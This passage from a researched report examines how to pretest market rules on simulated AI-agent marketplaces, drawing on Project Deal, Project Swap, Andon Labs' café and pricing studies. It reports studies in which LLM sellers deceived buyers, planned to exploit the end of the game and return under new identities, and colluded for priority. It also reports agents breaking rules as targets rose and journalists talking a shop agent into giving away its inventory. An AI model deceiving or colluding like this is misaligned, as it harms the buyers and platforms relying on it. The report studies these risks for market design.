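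**Firms can choose other models.** In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more, so a firm using Gemini might want to switch. Such choices can make a market less diverse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because they all fail together.

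**Developers can train agents on data from the new market.** Suppose a platform makes sellers keep one price all day, and a developer trains its next shopping agent on records of purchases there. The agent might learn which sellers usually cut their prices overnight and wait for those cuts. The rule would have caused this change, whereas an ordinary model update would have happened under any rule. The rule's designer can't easily pretest this effect, because they can't retrain another company's model. *ADAGE* (2025) offers a partial substitute, a simulation framework in which agents learn new behaviour as their environment changes and the environment changes in response.

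**Sellers and attackers can adapt to the buyers' agents.** This is the channel with the most direct evidence.

### What sellers gain by writing for AI buyers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and picks one. Agents differed in what they bought. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. Agents never chose some brands of stapler.

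The researchers then gave one seller an AI assistant. They ran 200 trials to measure each product's market share, and showed the assistant the shop page and these shares. The assistant rewrote the seller's product description to appeal to the buyer's agent, without inventing features. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials, changing only the description.

| Buyer's agent | Average gain in market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
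|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 1.4 |

These are large gains for a few changed words, since the average share among eight products is 12.5 percent. But the new text made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer's agent, while a phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

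Only one seller rewrote its description in each experiment. If all eight did, their average gain in market share would be zero, because shares add up to 100 percent. The sellers with the best software might still gain at the others' expense, and buyers would benefit only if the new descriptions helped their agents choose better products. A platform that tested two page layouts with the old descriptions would know little about how either would work once sellers began rewriting them.

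Sellers would also adapt to a platform's badges. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of a purchase from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. That increase would give sellers a strong incentive to meet the badge's criteria by any available means, including fake reviews if the criteria relied on ratings.

### Sellers that exploit a reputation rule

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop in which sellers could misdescribe their products and buyers could rate them afterwards. GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. A seller earned $4 on a good product described honestly, $1 on a poor one described honestly and $6 on a poor one described as good.

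The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. All of the sellers planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them, and 63 percent showed an intention to return under a new identity. Nobody had told them to do either. The sellers also made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run.

The researchers then let sellers attach a *warrant* to a product, a deposit that the buyer could claim if the description was false. The deposit was $8 for a product advertised as good, so a seller caught cheating would lose $2 instead of gaining $6. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better on average.

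The warrant's effect depended on the kind of pressure sellers faced. In another set of runs, the researchers sent the sellers messages about rising platform fees, debt or a price war. With warrants, deception almost vanished under the first two kinds of pressure. During a price war, however, there were 8.0 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. A designer who hadn't tested the price war would have overestimated the protection. These comparisons rest on five runs per condition. Even without warrants, deception was also much lower in the runs with messages than in the original ones, so opening a message channel may itself have changed the sellers' behaviour.

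Telling agents to behave well may not prevent such adaptation. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents competing for cheap computing time under a rule that let them pay a fee for guaranteed priority. Some pairs moved each other forward and delayed everyone else. Across their competition experiments, warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when exploitation was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

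### Testing again after participants adapt

A designer can include some of these responses through *iterated testing*. After a first test, participants may change their instructions, models or product descriptions to do better under the rule. The designer then tests the rule again with the new population and repeats this until nobody can gain by changing alone, a state economists call a Nash equilibrium. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early response to Lucas, similarly proposed simulating a policy while letting people's expectations adjust to it.

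Lee didn't run an iterated test, but the published profits are enough to work through one. The table shows the profits of two sellers using the row's model when the other two use the column's model. Zero is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| Two sellers use | Rivals: Gemini | Rivals: Claude | Rivals: DeepSeek | Rivals: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
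| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Suppose all four sellers start with DeepSeek, at an average price of 1.51. If two of them can switch together, they do best with Gemini, which raises their profit from 0.24 to 0.59 and the average price to 1.82. The remaining DeepSeek sellers now earn 0.87 but could earn 0.95 with Claude, so they switch too, and the price rises to 2.08. Neither pair can now gain by changing models. The other one-model markets all lead to the same combination of Gemini and Claude, which had the highest profits of all the markets Lee tested.

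The first test would have predicted a price not far above the competitive level, but the market settles slightly above the monopoly price. This is only an illustration, because the gap between 0.87 and 0.95 is small for 20 runs per market, and without that last switch the price would stay at 1.82. Lee also didn't test markets in which only one seller switches, which is how real firms would usually do it.

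### Why there may be no resting point

Sometimes every change in behavior gives someone a reason to make another. This could happen with Lei and colleagues' warrants if buyers could discover a product's true quality only by paying $1 for an inspection. If no seller cheats, inspections waste money, so buyers stop paying for them. Sellers can then earn $6 by cheating instead of $4 by being honest, so they start to cheat. Each inspection now recovers an $8 deposit, so buyers resume inspections and sellers become honest again.

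This cycle has a balance point only if participants on the same side don't all act alike. If an eighth of the sellers cheat and buyers inspect a quarter of their purchases, neither side gains by changing. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) proves that at least one such balance exists when two players choose from finite sets of prompts and may pick among them at random. The proof doesn't imply that repeated tests will find it, since copies of one model may all switch between cheating and honesty together and keep going around the cycle.

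In theory, a model could give its users the right mixture of advice. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses games in which a few language models each instruct many participants. If the game is played once and each model serves its own users as well as possible, the equilibria are the same as in the original game. Today's models may not choose their advice this way.

The rule may keep changing too. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one agent sets tax rates while others adjust how much they work, and periodic votes can replace the tax-setting agent. A designer who revises a rule after every test also gives participants something new to adapt to.

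Even a completed search covers only the strategies that the test could generate. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, in which each player picks a prompt from a list and a language model turns it into a choice of moves. The players can reach a pair of prompts that neither wants to change, even though their moves differ from the theoretical solution of playing each move a third of the time. If one player favoured rock, an opponent with a prompt outside the list could exploit this by playing paper.

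At a designer's request, AI agents can look for ways to manipulate a rule, as Caltech students did for the FCC, but copies of one model will tend to find the same tricks. An attacker using a different model, or a person with a new idea, may find others.

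## How do simulated markets compare with markets where real goods and money change hands?

The most direct way to check a pretest would be to simulate a rule, apply it in a live market and compare the outcome with the forecast. Few experiments with AI agents have involved real goods or money. In two of them, Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings. Andon Labs tested agents in Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business, and has since put such agents in charge of real businesses.

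### Four markets, one of them real

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco bought and sold their possessions through agents built on Claude. Before the market opened in December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Everyone got a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold.

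The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging system. Software looped through them at random, and on its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. People could not step in or approve a purchase.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In markets A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In B and C, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants could watch A and B, but they found out only after a survey that Anthropic would honour just the deals in A. The agents in A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

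A became a real market, and D a simulated one, only after trading had ended, when people exchanged the goods from A and ignored the deals from D. Both markets had the same people, goods and model, and participants could not intervene in either. They could watch A and not D, but they didn't know which deals would count. The agents in A had no reason to behave differently from those in D unless they knew that people were watching or that their deals counted. Anthropic's main account of the project doesn't specify what the agents were told about the stakes, or whether those in A had different information from the rest. If all four groups had the same information, any difference between A and D is due to chance, for example in the order of turns.

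D is therefore useful as a measure of luck, but not as a test of whether real money changes behaviour. For that, the agents would have to know that goods would change hands in one market and not in the other. The number of deals was fairly stable across the four markets, which had 782 in total. The three that didn't count averaged about 199, or 7 percent more than A. Part of this gap could come from the Haiku agents in two of the three.

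Exchanging real goods did reveal a kind of failure that agents can't detect alone. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one the participant already owned. A simulation without people would count this as a successful deal at an agreed price.

### What a stronger agent was worth

Project Deal is more informative about models, because Anthropic assigned them at random in markets B and C and could compare the same person's results with different models. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average agent took part in fewer than six deals per market. Forty-four items sold in both B and C, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. The median price across the four markets was only $12.

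The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Negotiations over a lab-grown ruby show how such gaps arose. Opus asked for $60, and several agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Using all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. If both sides use Opus, these effects almost cancel, and the price is only about 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. A designer who tested only an all-Opus market would therefore see ordinary prices and miss that people with weaker agents get worse prices in a mixed market, whether buying or selling.

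Participants didn't notice this disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal favoured neither side, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

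So a live market isn't always the better source of evidence. If Anthropic had run only market B and asked people whether they were satisfied, it would have found little wrong. It discovered the disadvantage by comparing sales of the same items in parallel markets, and in most of those markets no real goods or money changed hands.

### Did it help to bargain hard?

Some participants wanted a friendly agent. One didn't want to look like a haggler in front of coworkers, while another asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews who had asked for aggressive tactics. Sellers who had asked for them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive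 tactics did not pay less.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Its evidence on prices supports this better than its evidence on sales. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent and 5.2 points more likely to sell with an agent given aggressive instructions, but neither effect was statistically significant. Judging by the reported significance level, the 95 percent interval for aggressive instructions runs from about −8 to +18 points, so their true effect could be negative or larger than the effect of using Opus.

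The estimate is so imprecise partly because people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets. Anthropic could compare the same person's results with Opus and with Haiku, but not with a tough agent and a gentle one. People who asked for tough bargaining may also have had different things to sell.

### Books in six offices

In its next experiment, *Project Swap* (September 2026), Anthropic could vary the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to a trading floor to find them a better book. Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic score how well the agents represented them.

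An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61 percent of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books form, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is, but it gives the agent little information about which trades its person would want.

Suppose two agents swap books because each believes that the person it represents will prefer the other person's book. If each belief has a 61 percent chance of being right, independently of the other, both people end up better off in 37 percent of swaps, and one gains while the other loses in 48 percent. In the remaining 15 percent, both end up worse off, even if the agents negotiated flawlessly. Real agents should do somewhat better if they trade mainly when they are confident, since large differences in taste are easier to spot than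 small ones.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

Most of the simulated markets in earlier experiments leave out, by design, the loss that occurs when agents misjudge what their users want. Chupilkin told each buyer what a unit was worth to it, much as Smith had done for his buyers with a card. The agents in the call market therefore had correct information about the surplus when they realised 88.6 percent of it. If shopping agents have to guess their users' preferences, the real figure will be lower, perhaps by a lot.

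Missing information can also change which rule is best. In real life, a slow market that gives agents time to ask their users questions might do better than a fast one. The extra time wouldn't help in a simulation where every agent already knows its user's values. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is still weighing how often a negotiating agent should consult its user.

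According to the same article, participants gave their agents the ranked lists before trading. Anthropic's summary instead describes the lists as a way to score the agents. That fits the 61 percent figure better, because an agent that already had the list would have had little to guess.

### Why the model mattered more than the instructions

After the live trading, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did, though the instructions had some effect. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted a book that the person they represented had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one.

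This is surprising given the pricing games, where a single sentence about undercutting rivals moved prices a lot. One likely reason is that those agents made the same decision hundreds of times and watched each other's prices, so a slight preference for high or low prices could build on itself. A book swap or bicycle sale happens only once, and tough bargaining may either win a few dollars or lose the deal, so the gains and losses can offset each other.

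The model, by contrast, affects everything the agent does, including which partners it approaches and whether it recognises a good offer. With the ruby, Opus gained by starting with a high price and letting several buyers compete. A less capable agent might not manage this even if instructed to be ruthless.

The comparison also depends on which models and instructions Anthropic chose. Project Deal compared the company's strongest model with its smallest, a wide gap, while the instructions came from colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. A firm writing instructions for dealing with strangers could make them much more aggressive. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that companies might place agents under very different incentives.

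The reruns of Project Swap are close to what a market designer would do with a sandbox, because they start from the tastes of real people and change one thing at a time. But nobody took home a book from the reruns, so they can't show how people would have reacted to the result. Someone who got a bad book from a weak agent might give the next agent a longer interview, or not take part again.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real café

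Agents do very well in simulation. In results Andon Labs published in September 2026, five recent models each started with $500 and finished a simulated year with an average of between $9,235 and $15,515.

Andon Labs' first live counterpart to its simulation was a small shop in Anthropic's office, run by a Claude agent. Anthropic presented the shop as a test of how the simulated research translates to the physical world, and concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business. Performance seems to have improved since then. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that a year on, humans could hardly do much better. This is the builder's own assessment, and a balance sheet would be stronger evidence.

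Andon Labs later opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and, in mid-April 2026, a café in Stockholm. Baristas make the coffee, while an agent called Mona hires staff, orders supplies and manages the rest. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened, with a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details by itself. Within about a month, the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, according to the Associated Press (2026).

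Mona spent some of the money on setting up, which it handled competently. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It was worse at ordering supplies. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A staff member at Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so Mona forgot placing them.

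*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. In the simulation, these fees came to only about 1 percent of GPT-6 Sol's final balance and 5 percent of Opus 5.5's.

A better model might not make the café profitable. If Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, for example, the new agent might stop buying gloves, but it would still have to cover its costs from fewer than ten purchases a day. Even if profits rose after the switch, that wouldn't prove the model was responsible, because the start-up costs would be over, the season would have changed and more people would have heard of the café. Anthropic could isolate the model's effect because it ran markets side by side, but Andon Labs has only one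 café in Stockholm to observe.

Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine, and nobody offered it as a forecast for a café with employees. The office shop is a closer match, but its customers and products differed from the simulated ones, and the model running it changed over time. Without a live business that matches the simulated one, comparing high scores with real losses can't show that the benchmark made a false prediction or how large its error is.

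### What the simulation left out

A simulated business may lack customers who persistently try to talk the agent into giving away its stock. Customers in Vending-Bench may demand refunds, but they don't do this. Journalists in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom persuaded an AI agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

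In a market with thousands of customers, a few who enjoy arguing with agents can be enough to cause trouble, and they can tell others what worked. That matters even if most café customers just want coffee and are less motivated than journalists testing an AI shop. Suppose a platform wants to compare fixed prices with a rule that lets agents grant discounts at their own discretion. If the simulated customers can't argue, discretion may look like a harmless way to win extra sales. With customers like those in the newsroom, sellers could lose everything on their shelves. The error would bias the comparison because it affects only the discretionary rule.

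Physical details caused trouble too. In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas eventually put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

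In this case, people made the live business safer than a simulation without them would have been. A simulated café might have accepted the eggs, or rejected the order because its program didn't include any. It would be hard to write a simulation that contains every mistake an employee might catch. Andon Labs has tried to make Vending-Bench 2 more realistic by adding problems it had with real machines, but that works only for problems that have already happened.

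A simulation also has to assume how many customers there are. Real demand may be close to zero, as it was for the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench. On Andon Labs' page in December 2026, the five businesses with the smallest losses, between $18 and $95, had sold nothing. The two with the most sales, four each, had lost $134 and $177. Ranking the agents by profit at that point would have put those that did least at the top. In Vending-Bench, where customers turn up from the start, an agent that did nothing would finish far behind the recent models, because the daily fee would use up its $500 in 250 days.

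### Has anyone predicted a rule's effect and then measured it?

None of these projects has forecast how a market rule would affect AI agents and then measured the effect in a live market. Project Deal and Project Swap compared models and instructions but kept the trading rules the same, and Andon Labs' businesses have shown how single agents cope with ordinary commerce. Hut and Masoero compared simulated effects with measured ones, but for advertisements shown to human shoppers. Others may have run such a test on a market rule, but these experiments don't show how often a designer would choose the right rule by relying on a sandbox.

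Anthropic nearly had the means to make such a comparison. It had live trading floors in six offices and software that could rerun each one. It could have simulated two trading rules, recorded its prediction of which would leave people with books they preferred, and then used one rule in three offices and the other in the remaining three.

Even then, the result would have been hard to interpret. There are 20 ways to choose three offices out of six, so even if the rule made no difference, the three offices with the favoured rule would all do better than the other three about one time in 20. Any less consistent result would be weak evidence, because offices also differ in their readers and their books. Letting each office trade under both rules would remove some of these differences, but people would have learned from the first round before starting the second. A designer could rerun the simulation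 thousands of times and predict that one rule is better by three percentage points, but could not confirm a difference that small with six offices.

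## How should a designer run a pretest and decide on a rule?

Nobody knows how often a pretest picks the right rule, so a designer needs a procedure that prevents what errors it can before launch and reveals the rest soon after. Suppose AI agents trade used phones on a platform where sellers post their prices. The platform is considering a call market, which would collect bids and asks for an hour and then match them.

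### Writing down the decision first

The platform should start by writing down which result would make it switch rules. It should specify the measure, because the best rule depends on it. In Chupilkin's comparison of five trading rules, the call market was the most efficient, posted offers gave buyers the largest gains, and bargaining had the prices closest to the competitive range. A platform that chose its measure after seeing these results could justify any of the three rules.

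The plan should also state the smallest difference that matters. If the possible gains from trade are $2 million a year and a call market costs $100,000 more to run, it pays for itself only if it raises efficiency by at least 5 percentage points.

Finally, the plan needs a default for unclear results, which will be common. Zhu and Chang call a conclusion *invalid* if the test has a known fault, such as different software for the two rules, and *inconclusive* if the test is too imprecise. Neither verdict means the rules are equally good. The platform might decide in advance to keep posted prices in either case, and give the plan to an outsider so that nobody can quietly change it later.

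### What to include in the test

The results may depend on the models, instructions and scaffolds, so the platform should test each rule with every combination of them. Two rules, four models, three sets of instructions and two scaffolds make 48 combinations. Changing one thing at a time would take fewer runs, but it would miss an instruction that causes problems only with one model under one rule. Some markets should also mix models, because one-model markets are a poor guide to mixed ones.

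The test should include simple scripted agents whose correct result the designer can work out by hand. In Chupilkin's market, for example, suppose every buyer bids its true value and every seller asks its true cost:

- The call market should realise the whole surplus of 120.
- Bilateral bargaining should average 101.25, or 84 percent.
- With posted offers, if every buyer picks the cheapest seller, only one of them gets a unit. The surplus should average 47.5, or 40 percent.

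If the software reports other figures, it has a fault that the designer should fix before paying for any language models. The designer can also use scripts to check whether the test can detect the problem a rule is meant to solve. If a refund rule is meant to stop fraud, a scripted seller that always sends broken phones should do worse under it. Zhu and Chang used a scripted hotel in this way, as part of their four checks on whether a simulation measures what it is meant to measure.

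*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, recommends starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding complexity gradually. It also suggests injecting faults, such as delayed replies and corrupted messages, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them. Delays could matter for the phone platform, because a message that arrives a minute late may miss the hourly call market but would hardly affect a posted price.

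Some runs should be long and put the agents under growing pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in simulated economic roles, such as setting wages. Some agents followed the rules at first and would have passed a short test with a fixed target, but they began to break the rules as their performance targets rose.

### How many runs are enough?

Efficiency varies from run to run even when the designer changes nothing. Suppose its standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically lie from their average, is 15 points, and the platform wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two rules. The number of runs it needs for each rule is

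n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 141

The 1.96 means that if the rules were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. With 141 runs per rule, the platform would treat any observed gap above 3.5 points as real.

The number of runs rises quickly as the difference gets smaller or the results more variable.

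| Difference to detect | Runs per rule, standard deviation 15 | Runs per rule, standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 9 | 35 |
| 10 points | 35 | 141 |
| 5 points | 141 | 565 |
| 2 points | 883 | 3,532 |

The figure of 15 is an assumption, so the platform should first run each rule perhaps twenty times to estimate its own figure. Comparing more rules also takes more runs of each rule. Five rules form ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce false alarms too often. A simple correction is to test each pair at the 0.5 percent level, which raises the requirement from 141 runs per rule to about 240.

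Researchers often use far fewer runs. Chupilkin ran each model ten times under each rule, and *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, ranks models by their average final wealth over ten runs. Ten runs may be enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but at a standard deviation of 15 points, a designer comparing two rules with ten runs each would reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

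A small market is cheap to simulate repeatedly. One of Chupilkin's runs takes at most 40 decisions (eight agents over five periods), so running each of the five rules 141 times with one model would take at most about 28,000 decisions. Long simulations can be expensive. If each run cost as much as a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, comparing two rules with 282 runs would cost about $29,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $134,000 with Opus 5.5. The platform can save money by testing both rules with the same phones, buyers and order of arrival in each pair of runs. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, it needs only half as many runs.

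### Runs of one model are not a sample of models

With 141 runs of GPT-5 per rule, the platform would know quite precisely how GPT-5 behaves, but it would have learned nothing about Gemini.

Zhu and Chang faced the same problem when they repeated the negotiations of four simulated hotel guests. They averaged the repetitions for each guest, which left four independent results. With so few, their test could reliably detect only an effect of about 181, nearly five times the 37.6 they had measured. If other guests varied as much as these four, they would have needed about 45 guests to detect an effect of 37.6. More repetitions with the same four would mostly have made the results for those four more precise.

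The same arithmetic applies to models. In Chupilkin's results, the call market leads the double auction by 11.9 points with GPT-5 mini, 9.1 with GPT-5 and 64.8 with Gemini, but trails it by 17.6 with Claude Sonnet. The average lead is 17 points. If the four models were a random sample from a large pool, the 95 percent interval for the pool's average would run from −38 to 72 points. Running each model a thousand times would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the spread comes from differences between models. The call market's lead over posted offers varies much less across models, with an interval from 7 to 37 points.

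Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the four models are not a random sample. Two come from the same company, and all four date from 2025.

A designer should therefore report results for each model separately and say how often the ranking changes across models, instructions and scaffolds. The phone platform would try both rules with 24 combinations of model, instructions and scaffold. If the call market leads in 22 of them, the two exceptions deserve a closer look, especially if many traders are likely to use them.

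### Choosing when the models disagree

If the platform knows which models its traders will use, it can weight the results accordingly. Often it doesn't know, and then it can use one of two cautious criteria. The first is to choose the rule whose worst result with any model is best. The second is to choose the rule whose largest *regret* is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best rule for the same model. With Claude Sonnet, for instance, the double auction realised 81.4 percent of the surplus and the call market 63.8 percent, so choosing the call market has a regret of 17.6 points.

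| Rule | Worst efficiency (percent) | Model | Largest regret (points) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 63.8 | Claude Sonnet | 17.6 | Claude Sonnet |
| Posted offers | 54.8 | Claude Sonnet | 31.8 | Gemini |
| Posted bids | 51.1 | Claude Sonnet | 40.2 | Gemini |
| Double auction | 35.2 | Gemini | 64.8 | Gemini |
| Bilateral bargaining | 33.2 | Claude Sonnet | 48.2 | Claude Sonnet |

Both criteria favour the call market. It is the best rule for three of the four models, so its regret with them is zero. It is second best with Claude Sonnet, and even that result is better than every other rule's worst result.

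The two criteria can rank rules differently. Here they give the same top three rules but differ on which is last. Bargaining has the lowest efficiency, 33.2 percent with Claude Sonnet, but Claude Sonnet also did fairly badly under several other rules, so bargaining does not have the largest regret. The double auction does, because Gemini did so well in the call market.

Both criteria can also give a single model too much influence. If the platform couldn't run a call market, either criterion would lead it to choose posted offers over the double auction, although the double auction is more efficient with every model except Gemini. If the other three models are equally common, posted offers have the higher average efficiency only when Gemini's share exceeds about 35 percent. A platform with few Gemini users would therefore give up a lot of efficiency to protect itself against a rare problem.

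The call market's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. Its worst result is 9 points above that of posted offers, but with ten runs each and a standard deviation of 15, that gap could easily be due to chance. The platform should therefore run the Claude Sonnet comparison many more times before relying on it.

Neither criterion sets a limit on how badly an untested model could do. If the next model were a random draw from the same pool as the other four, it would have a one-in-five chance of doing worse in the call market than any of them. A new release may differ from those four more than a random draw would. Adding models to a test can lower a rule's worst result but never raise it, so a rule tested with four models will tend to look safer than one tested with forty.

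### Theorems, pretests and pilots

A theorem or a live pilot can answer some questions that a pretest can't. The table compares the three.

| Method | Main cost | Speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | Expert time | Immediate if a proof exists | Agents that make mistakes, or collude where the proof assumes they act alone |
| Pretest | Model fees and software | Hours to weeks | Agents and customers left out of the simulation, and effects of suspecting a test |
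| Live pilot | Losses to real people | Weeks to months | Rare events, and effects that appear only at full scale |

It makes sense to start with theory, because a proof can be reused without extra work. The pretest can then focus on what the proof does not cover. For a strategy-proof rule, that includes whether the agents understand the rule and whether they form cartels.

A pilot should come last and test only the one or two rules that survived the pretest. Of the three methods, only the pilot includes real customers, but the platform can't measure efficiency in it because it doesn't know what a phone is worth to each buyer. The pretest should therefore also predict things the platform can observe, such as sales, refunds and complaints. Chupilkin's agents made 2.55 trades per period in the call market and 1.52 with posted offers, so the platform might expect sales to rise under a call market.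 If they don't, it has reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

The platform also has to decide how to assign the two rules. If half the sellers used one rule and half used the other for the same phones at the same time, buyers' agents would move to whichever side had better prices. The pilot would then measure how the rules work in competition, not how each would work alone. The platform could instead assign a rule at random to each kind of phone, or alternate the rules from week to week.

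*Prediction Arena* (2026) shows how to limit the damage. It let AI agents trade with real money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Each agent had its own $10,000 account and could put at most 15 percent of it into one market, so a single bad bet could cost a new account no more than $1,500. Software blocked trades that an agent couldn't afford, and people regularly checked that the agents were behaving normally.

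These limits also reduce what a designer can learn from a pilot. The agents in *Prediction Arena* traded too little to move prices. A similarly small pilot of the call market couldn't show how sellers would react once most of their sales went through that market.

### Monitoring the live market

To notice when a rule stops working as expected, the platform needs a predicted range for each quantity it can observe. This range is easy to make too narrow. Suppose 141 simulated weeks average 250 sales, with a standard deviation of 15. The average is accurate to about 2.5 sales either way, but a single week will normally fall between about 221 and 279. An alarm based on the range for the average would go off in nearly nine weeks out of ten, even if the simulation were perfect.

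Even with the wider range, chance alone would put two or three weeks a year outside it. The platform could check the records after one unusual week and retest after two in a row. A sudden rise in complaints or losses may call for faster action.

If the platform uses a language model to check the agents' messages for fraud, that model should come from a different family than the traders' models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends this because copies of one model can make the same mistakes. A monitor built on the traders' model might accept the same bad argument they did.

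### When to test again

The platform should retest when live results fall outside the predicted range. Customers may already have lost money by then, so it should also retest after any major model release or large shift in market share.

The release of a new AI model can matter even if few traders have adopted it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which a regulator sets the rules and two people each choose an AI model to act for them. It points out that, in theory, giving participants more options can reduce total welfare even under the best available rule. For example, a new model might be better at hiding a phone's defects. Each seller would gain by using it, but once they all did, buyers might stop trusting any of them.

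The platform can't leave this testing to the model's developer. Developers publish system cards, which describe their own tests of a new model, but Anderson found in August 2026 that these contained almost no tests of several agents together. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

The earlier results determine how large a shift in market share should trigger a retest. Suppose traders use only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. If the platform averages Chupilkin's one-model results, weighted by market share, the call market is ahead of the double auction until Claude Sonnet's share reaches about 34 percent. A rise from 5 to 15 percent would hardly matter, while a rise from 30 to 40 percent could reverse the choice. Mixed markets may behave differently from this average, so the platform should retest well before the share reaches 34 percent.

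Financial regulation offers a precedent. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, has published guidance on supervising algorithmic trading. According to the law firm Linklaters, trading firms must test each strategy before deploying it and after any material change. The phone platform could likewise require traders to report changes to their agent's model or instructions. But it would still need to run its own test, because strategies that work well separately can cause problems when used together.

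A retest can be much smaller than the original test, because the platform can rerun only the comparison that decided its choice, with the new model alone and mixed with the existing ones. The retest should also include one model that never changes, such as a saved copy of an open-weight model. If that model's results change too, the likely cause is the platform's own software. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend measuring drift against an internal baseline and regularly updating simulations to match the current market.

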